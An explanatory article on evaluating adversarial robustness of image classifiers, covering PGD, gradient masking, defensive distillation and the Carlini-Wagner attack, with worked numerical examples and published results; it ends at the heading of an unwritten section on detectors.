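# Carlini-Wagner and spatial attacks: what a robustness test misses when it relies on PGD

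## What a robustness score means and how gradient-sign attacks produce it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, so that a person still sees the same thing but the classifier gives a wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences against them ever since. To test a defence, they attack the defended classifier and count how many test images it still labels correctly. The resulting score depends as much on the attack as on the classifier. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the network's error in many small steps.

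### The terms of the test

A network that sorts images into C classes first computes C raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Training needs a number for how wrong the prediction is. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y for the true class y, which depends only on differences between logits:

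L = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i − z_y))

If a three-class network outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, it gives that class a probability of 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If an attacker can change the logits to 1, 2 and 0, the loss rises to 1.41 and the network predicts the second class instead.

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's answers. Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, following the principle from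 cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a distance limit. The attacker may choose any image within a radius epsilon (ε) of the original, and the set of such images is called the Lp ball. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines three common distances. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels, is a change of 0.031 in L-infinity, 1.74 in L2 and 1,024 in L0. Shifting a single value by 0.5 is a change of 0.5 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 1 in L0. An L-infinity ball of radius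 8/255 and an L2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore each contain images that the other leaves out, and a network can withstand every image in one ball but fail on images in the other. None of these distances matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, but they are convenient because they are exact.

### Robust accuracy, and why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the ball. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the smallest change to each image that causes an error. The true robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images for which that change is longer than ε. Nobody can normally compute this share. An attack may fail to find a change that causes an error, and any it does find is at least as long as the smallest one, so the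 measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A weak attack raises the score just as a good defence does, and readers can't tell from the score alone which one they are seeing.

A bound from the other side takes a proof. A verifier is a program that tries to show, for a given image, that no point in the ball changes the label. The share of images for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy, and the true value lies between the two:

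certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Exact verification is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so practical verifiers use approximations or run for a very long time. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods that aim at provable robustness, reports a network for MNIST (handwritten digits) that keeps 98.95% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1 but has a certified accuracy of almost 0%. The network isn't necessarily fragile, since the verifier may simply be unable to handle it, but its true robust accuracy is known only to lie between about 0 and 98.95%. A second network in the same benchmark, trained with verification in mind, scores 98.58% under attack and 98.52% certified, which narrows the true figure to a range of less than a tenth of a point.

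Most networks come without a useful certificate, so their robustness can only be tested by attacking them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check on whether an attack is strong enough. The test alters the defended network as little as possible to guarantee that it has an adversarial example inside the ball, then runs the original attack again. An attack that misses this planted example is too weak to support the robustness claim about the unaltered network. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because other adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted one.

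A score is also meaningful only alongside its epsilon, the largest change allowed per pixel. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One network, hardened against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, kept 72.98% accuracy at that epsilon but only 8.35% at 0.2. This result comes from a single small architecture on an easy dataset, but Scionis and colleagues also found that nearly every published defence they ranked changed place when they used an epsilon other than the customary one.

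### One step along the sign of the gradient

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

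Here x is the image, θ stands for the network's weights, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For a linear classifier, no change within the same L-infinity limit shifts the score more than the sign step. Suppose the score for the true class is w · x + b, with one weight for each of the 3,072 inputs. A change δ moves the score by w · δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i. No δ_i may exceed ε in size, so the sum cannot exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The sign step reaches that limit because it changes every input by the full ε and gives all the terms the same sign. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the terms mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. Goodfellow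 and colleagues used this sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. Thousands of tiny changes add up, and the total grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity distance stays the same. They tested the sign step on a logistic regression model, which is linear in this sense, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the sign step raised the error rate to 99%.

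A deep network is not linear. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and the gradient at the original image describes only the piece containing that image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The original gradient is therefore out of date after a full step of ε. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss for the first 3/255 and lowers it after that. FGSM moves the full 8/255 in one step and may end with a lower loss than it started with. An attacker who moves 2/255 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step will see the sign flip after the second step and turn back.

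### Projected gradient descent

PGD is this repeated correction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) built on an earlier iterated version of FGSM and made PGD the standard attack. One run against an L-infinity limit goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point x⁰ inside the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α along its sign.
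3. Project back into the ball: any value that has drifted more than ε from the original returns to the edge, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to the permitted pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

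(Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

PGD attacks can differ greatly in strength depending on their settings. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 during training and twenty for their hardest test, both at ε = 8/255. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14/255, which is less than the 16/255 width of its allowed range, while twenty are more than enough to cross it. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run had not converged and its robustness score was too high. They estimate that white-box attacks at this radius usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they know of cases that took a million.

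### Adversarial training and the case for PGD as a stand-in

PGD can also be used for defence. At each step, adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current network and trains it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over images, of the largest loss an attacker can reach inside the ball. PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation.

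Goodfellow and colleagues had done this earlier with FGSM, and their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist the single step without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues found that networks they trained on FGSM examples at larger radii overfitted to that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. More recent one-step methods can still lose robustness as the ball grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a one-step method with a random start keeps 43.17% accuracy at 8/255 and 0% at 12/255, while GradAlign, another fast method, keeps about 30% at the larger radius.

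Mądry and colleagues argued that a network trained and tested against PGD would probably also resist better attacks of the same general kind. The loss inside the ball has many separate peaks, so in principle PGD could keep climbing the low ones. To check, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and recorded the final loss of every run. The runs ended far apart from one another, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. If the peaks are all about equally high, an attacker gains little by reaching a different one. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss (a "first-order" attack) would find much higher peaks than PGD, so robustness to PGD would carry over to all such attacks. Since practically all large-scale optimisation in machine learning is first-order, this would cover most of what an attacker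 could realistically try.

The conjecture was reasonable and had better evidence behind it than most evaluations of the time, but it is narrower than its later use suggests. The paper acknowledges that random restarts might miss isolated higher peaks in the loss. The experiment covered only the L-infinity ball, so its results don't apply to images outside it. It also relied on informative gradients, which the tested networks had.

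An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also miss errors because a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. With ten classes, a network can be right when the true class has a probability just above 0.1, if the other nine each have slightly less, and the loss is then close to log 10, or 2.30. If the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, the network is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. The attack may therefore pass over a misclassified point and end at a correctly classified one with a higher loss. Other gradient-based attacks may find errors that PGD misses by using a different objective, such as the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, which compares two logits directly.

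### When the gradients carry no information

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. It is easy to produce by accident. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which logit is largest, so every label and every adversarial example stays the same. But logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 400, 100 and 0, and the softmax gives the true class a probability that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, PGD stays where it started, and the score goes up even though the network is no safer.

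Athalye and colleagues looked for this effect in nine defences from ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers, and found that seven depended on it. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. For the first group, the researchers ran the defence unchanged when computing the label, but replaced the problematic operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Using techniques like this, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within each paper's threat model. These were adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without them as having very little value.

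Gradient masking can be detected with a few checks. A single-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one, and an attack without gradients should not succeed more often than one that uses them. Random sampling inside the ball should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. With an unlimited perturbation budget, any attack should succeed every time, because it can replace the whole image. A result that breaks one of these rules points to a fault in the attack. These checks take little effort, but people still skip them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a recent defence whose loss surface is so spiky that plain gradient descent had little chance of working. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the masking.

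### What "stronger than PGD" can mean

People call an attack stronger than PGD on the strength of quite different findings, and the consequences for a published score differ accordingly.

If another attack finds errors that PGD misses in the same ball, the PGD score was too high. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracies for public ImageNet classifiers at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, under PGD with 100 steps and under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks in which an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. For eleven of these classifiers, the PGD figure is higher by 2.3 to 6.0 points. That error is modest for networks of this kind, but it is enough to reverse a ranking. A Wide ResNet leads a small vision transformer 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trails it 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

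An attack may also find smaller changes. PGD searches for any error within a fixed budget, while a minimum-norm attack, the best known being Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. If PGD fails at 8/255 and a minimum-norm attack succeeds at 7/255, the score at 8/255 was too high. If PGD succeeds at 8/255 and the other attack needs only 3/255, the score at 8/255 doesn't change. The second attack has only shown that the model fails at a smaller budget, where PGD might have succeeded too. The comparison is valid only when both attacks use the same distance measure, because a change that is very small in L2 distance may still alter a few pixels by far more than an L-infinity limit allows.

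Finally, an attack may search a different set of images, for instance by rotating the picture or shifting its pixels sideways instead of recolouring them. Its success rate, however high, does not change the original score. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that succeeds with L-infinity changes below 0.1 is useful evidence about the defence's practical value, but it does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover such changes. The case is different if the defence was claimed to be robust in general.

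## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation is a training method that, for some months in 2016, looked close to a general defense against adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut one attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, and traced most of the earlier attacks' failures to the way computers handle very small numbers. Those attacks predate PGD in its present form, but several of them computed gradients through the softmax, as PGD usually does, and PGD can fail on distilled networks in the same way.

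### Training on softened labels

Distillation began as a way to compress neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, then trained a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than a label. If the large network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the small network learns that the two digits can look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept the procedure but made both networks the same size, because they wanted to resist attacks rather than compress the network.

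The procedure relies on a modified softmax, which divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 20 the same logits give 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31. Defensive distillation has four steps.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
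2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. Their argument starts from the derivative of a class probability with respect to one pixel value x_j:

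∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature T shrinks this derivative because the factor 1/T is smaller and the probabilities are flatter. At test time T returns to 1 and the factor disappears, but Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to preserve the low sensitivity the network had learned at high temperature. They acknowledged that this step needed further formal analysis.

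Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It ranks the input values by how strongly each one favours a chosen target class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and repeats. For each of 100 images, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 values. On MNIST the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% on the ordinary network to 0.45% on one distilled at temperature T = 100, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, with success rates on MNIST of 91% at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At T = 20 the distilled networks scored 99.05% on MNIST and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.51% and 80.95% for the ordinary ones.

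Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack uses. On the ordinary network, 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient size above 0.001. On the network distilled at T = 100, only 172 did, and the average had dropped below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 images. They took this as confirmation that distillation had made the network smoother.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that a second attack, FGSM, also failed. Run on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of them against the ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against the network distilled at T = 100. JSMA changes a few pixels by a lot and FGSM changes every pixel by a little, so a defence that stopped both seemed somewhat general. However, neither attack was designed around how distillation works.

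### How the gradients vanished

The argument about the factor 1/T holds only if the logits stay the same size, but they grow during training. Training with cross-entropy favors confident predictions, and a network whose logits are divided by 100 can still be confident if it makes them about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. When the distilled network is then run at temperature 1, these large logits go into the softmax undivided.

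Suppose a distilled network with three classes outputs logits of 130, 10 and −20, and the first class is correct. The two highest logits are 120 apart, so the softmax should give the second class a probability of e⁻¹²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for the second class and exactly 1 for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the three logits is (p₁ − 1, p₂, p₃), which the computer evaluates as (0, 0, 0).

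Suppose that brightening one pixel slightly would raise the second logit by 2 and lower the first by 1. The exact probability of the second class would rise about twentyfold, but the stored value would remain zero. The difference between the two logits would shrink from 120 to 117. The gradient of that difference with respect to the logits is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, however large they are, so an attacker who follows it to reduce the difference would still brighten the pixel.

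The gradient starts to degrade at much smaller gaps. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic the gradient for the true class's logit rounds to zero once that logit leads the others by about 16.6, because the standard formula adds a number to 1 that is too small to change the rounded sum. Logits of 9, −9 and −9 are enough. The gradients for the other classes survive up to a lead of about 88, so between those two values an attack can use the gradient to raise the wrong classes' logits but not to lower the true one. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the first threshold is only about 5.5. Barron and colleagues give a corrected formula that keeps the whole gradient up to a lead of about 88, but it would not help with a gap of 120.

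Whether the gradient disappears also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack tries to raise −log p_y for the true class y, and the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. A targeted attack tries to lower −log p_t for a chosen wrong class t. According to Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, the useful part of its gradient scales with p_y − p_t until the attack succeeds, and on a confident network that difference is close to 1. In exact arithmetic, a targeted cross-entropy attack on a distilled network would therefore still have a gradient to follow. It loses that gradient if the program rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm. If an attack differentiates the probabilities themselves, its gradient shrinks towards zero even in exact arithmetic. Papernot and colleagues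 had used this form of JSMA against distilled networks.

Their gradient measurements fit this explanation. They computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest number with full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, and nearly four fifths of their images had average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰. The distilled network's probabilities were almost flat around those images, but this flatness comes from the scale of the logits and is not a measure of the distance to the nearest wrong label.

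Using logits instead of probabilities does not make every attack work on distilled networks. The original JSMA used logits and failed for a different reason. It scores a pixel by how much changing it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of all the others, which gives the least likely class the same weight as the most likely one. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, JSMA does not select that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Distillation makes these irrelevant logit changes about T times larger.

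Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They caution that the comparison is unfair because they had tuned their changes to the attack for distilled networks.

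Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed against distillation after they divided the logits in the same way, and that they could not explain why. Rounding therefore accounts for much of the early attacks' failure, but not all of it.

### The smallest change as an optimisation problem

Later in 2016, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner built a new attack from its parts instead of repairing an old one. It is targeted and looks for the smallest change δ that gives the image x a chosen wrong label t:

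minimise D(x, x + δ), subject to C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here D is the L0, L2 or L-infinity distance and C is the predicted label. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition on the label directly, since a label either changes or doesn't and has no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that falls to zero when the label becomes t, and add it to the distance as a penalty with weight c:

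minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), with the pixels still between 0 and 1

A one-pixel example shows the effect of the weight c. The distance is δ², and the penalty is 3 − 6δ up to δ = 0.5, where the label changes, and zero after that. The attack minimizes the distance plus c times the penalty. With c = 0.1 the minimum is at δ = 0.3, so the attack stops before the label changes. With c = 1/6 or more the minimum is at exactly 0.5, since going further would increase the distance without lowering the penalty.

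### Seven objectives and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective f on ordinary MNIST networks. Two of their printed formulas do not meet the condition they set for f (one has the wrong sign and the other takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive), so the table describes all seven in words. A "smoothed" margin replaces the sharp corner at zero with a curve. The last column gives the average L2 length of the changes for a random target class, relative to that of the best objective. It is blank for objectives that often failed, because their averages cover only the easier images.

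| Objective | Success, random target | Success, hardest target | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Probability margin: best rival minus target | 44% | 18% | |
| Probability margin, smoothed | 44% | 17% | |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 55% | 24% | |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 100% | 1.03 |
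| Logit margin: best rival minus target | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Logit margin, smoothed | 100% | 100% | 1.02 |

In Carlini and Wagner's tests of seven attack objectives, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with changes about a quarter larger than the best objective's. Three others failed on roughly half the images, so Carlini and Wagner are too harsh in calling cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

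Carlini and Wagner explain the differences between objectives by the weight c, which has to keep the penalty and the distance in proportion for the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so a single c works throughout. The target's probability instead follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the original image, so c has to be very large before the attack moves at all. For the shortfall objective, it averaged 10⁶. Once the attack has left the flat part, the slope grows exponentially, and the same c makes the attack reduce the penalty as fast as possible, regardless of distance. For one of the weaker objectives, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times steeper.

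The winner, the logit margin, is now widely known as the margin loss or the C&W loss. With one more parameter, it reads:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. In the example with logits 130, 10 and −20 and the second class as the target, f is 120. The third class does not affect f, which avoids the mistake of the original JSMA. The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before the attack stops. At κ = 0, the setting for most of the experiments, the search settles where the label changes. At κ = 20, it continues until the target's logit leads by 20, so the network misclassifies the example with high confidence.

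The logarithm of the target's probability came within 3% of the logit margin in this comparison, so on an ordinary network the choice between the two hardly matters. The logit margin works much better on networks with saturated outputs, because it is computed before the softmax.

### The search

Each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce this. Clipping the pixels after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them only inside f can leave the search stuck: once a pixel has gone well beyond 1, small adjustments have no effect on f and its gradient is zero. The method they adopted replaces each pixel with a function of a new, unrestricted variable w:

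x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. This method is not essential, since clipping after each step did slightly better with the logit margin on random targets, producing perturbations that were 2% shorter on average.

The complete L2 attack on one image and one target class runs as follows.

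1. Choose a value for c.
2. Minimise the squared L2 distance plus c times the margin loss over w, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.
3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one. Repeat this as a binary search and keep the closest adversarial example.
4. Start again from random points near the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example so far, in case the first search ended in a poor local minimum.
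5. Round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of a real image file. If rounding spoils the attack, adjust single pixels by one level at a time until it works again.

Searching for the smallest successful c is a rule of thumb. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases it gave a change within 5% of the best over all values of c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. Rounding matters more than it did for earlier attacks because the new attack could succeed with changes of only a level or two. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects it. The repair in step 5 never failed, and all the reported success rates are for rounded images.

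### Changing few pixels, or every pixel slightly

The L0 distance has no gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. It first lets every pixel change, then estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f. It fixes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example, the L0 attack returns the last one found. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them, and it never removes one it has added.

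The L-infinity distance has a gradient, but a poor one, because only the largest change affects it. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the distance penalises only the first. The search reduces that one, lets the second grow past it, and then swings back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change in proportion to how far it exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(δ_i − τ, 0)

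The printed formula omits the absolute value needed to account for decreases in brightness. The threshold starts at 1. If every change is below the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10% and searches again; otherwise, it stops.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 following the original recipe and ran all three versions of their attack on them. Every attack reached its target class on every image. They counted an attack as a success however large a change it made to the image, so the distances are more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average distances for a random target class, with L0 in pixels and the others on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

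| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The L0 and L-infinity attacks found adversarial examples well within the limits used in both earlier evaluations, although the comparison is between separately trained networks. Papernot and colleagues had allowed 112 changed values and reported that 0.45% of attacks succeeded on MNIST. The L0 attack needed to change 19 pixels on average, and 36 for the hardest target class. Papernot and McDaniel had allowed FGSM to change each pixel by 0.3, while the L-infinity attack needed 0.18, or 0.25 for the hardest class.

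Distillation did have some effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 and L-infinity changes needed to fool the network almost doubled. Carlini and Wagner write that distillation added almost no value and describe the L-infinity results as about equal, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Still, the average L-infinity change on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was 0.023, or about 6/255, below the 8/255 that later became the usual budget for this dataset. Almost doubling such a small distance is much weaker protection than stopping 95% of attacks.

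Carlini and Wagner also repeated Papernot and colleagues' temperature experiment. As T rose from 1 to 100, the success rate of the older attack, JSMA, fell as it had in the original experiment, but the average size of the changes made by the L2 attack stayed level, with a correlation of −0.05 with temperature.

### The transfer test with high-confidence examples

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. An attacker can therefore attack an ordinary network and submit the results to a defended one, without using the defended network's gradients. The second network may still correctly classify examples that barely cross the first network's decision boundary, so Carlini and Wagner used κ to push them further across.

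Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They recommend this test for any new defence, particularly one that blocks gradients completely, and ask its proposers to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended network fail against it.

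The transfer test can expose a false claim of robustness, but it is a poor measure of how much an image must change to fool the defended network. A higher κ requires a larger change, so an example that transfers at κ = 40 is further from the original than the nearest image the defended network misclassifies. Failure to transfer does not establish robustness either, because the defended network may have adversarial examples of its own.

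### How much of the gain comes from the attack, and at what cost

On ordinary networks, the new attacks improved on earlier ones by amounts that varied widely with the distance measure. JSMA changed three to four times as many pixels as the new L0 attack on MNIST, and could not run on ImageNet. DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack that treats the network as linear at each step, needed an average change of 0.85 for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17 for the new attack. For L-infinity, the main competitor was iterative gradient sign, which is essentially PGD without the random start, and the results were close. For a random target, the new attack needed an average change of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for iterative gradient sign. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed a smaller change than the new attack,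 0.0078 against 0.0092, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are never worse. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the average change for a random target was 0.006 with the new attack and 0.01 with iterative gradient sign.

The L-infinity version is about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign. The other versions take between 2 and 100 times as long as earlier attacks for the same distance metric. To compare the seven objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for a single image and target, but they note that Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image. That is a short time for an attacker, but it adds up over a test set of 10,000 images and makes the method too slow to generate examples at every step of adversarial training.

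An evaluator can get part of the benefit with much less computation by keeping PGD and replacing only its loss. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step PGD on published CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss. A defence based on neural level sets, which had 81.30% accuracy on clean images, kept 79.12% under the cross-entropy attack but only 40.07% under the margin-loss attack. A network from fast adversarial training kept 45.75% with cross-entropy and 45.81% with the margin loss, so changing the loss did not strengthen the attack on that network.

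Rescaling the logits works about as well as abandoning the softmax. When Yu and colleagues divided the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy, the level-set defence fell to 40.15%. Carlini and Wagner had divided by T, which an attacker can do only when the defence has a known temperature, whereas this version computes the divisor from the image. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes another CIFAR-10 experiment in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant fixed this and made PGD's result much more accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) applies the same remedy to a later defence that had looked robust to plain PGD. The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so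 an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The AutoAttack suite therefore uses a scaled variant, the DLR loss.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade their defence and named gradient masking as one cause. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image, with randomly disabled neurons, to measure the network's uncertainty, and it gives the second network an extra "outlier" class for doubtful inputs. On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, against 98.41% without distillation. It corrected or flagged a large share of FGSM and JSMA examples with an L2 length below 4. Examples from a surrogate network, made without the defended network's gradients, did about as well as direct attacks, which suggested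 to Papernot and McDaniel that the revision suffers less from masking. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, the defence still had a gap for κ between 2 and 2.5, and they described their evaluation as preliminary. The outlier class also made the network partly a detector of adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner next attacked detectors with the same method.

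## Ten detectors of adversarial examples

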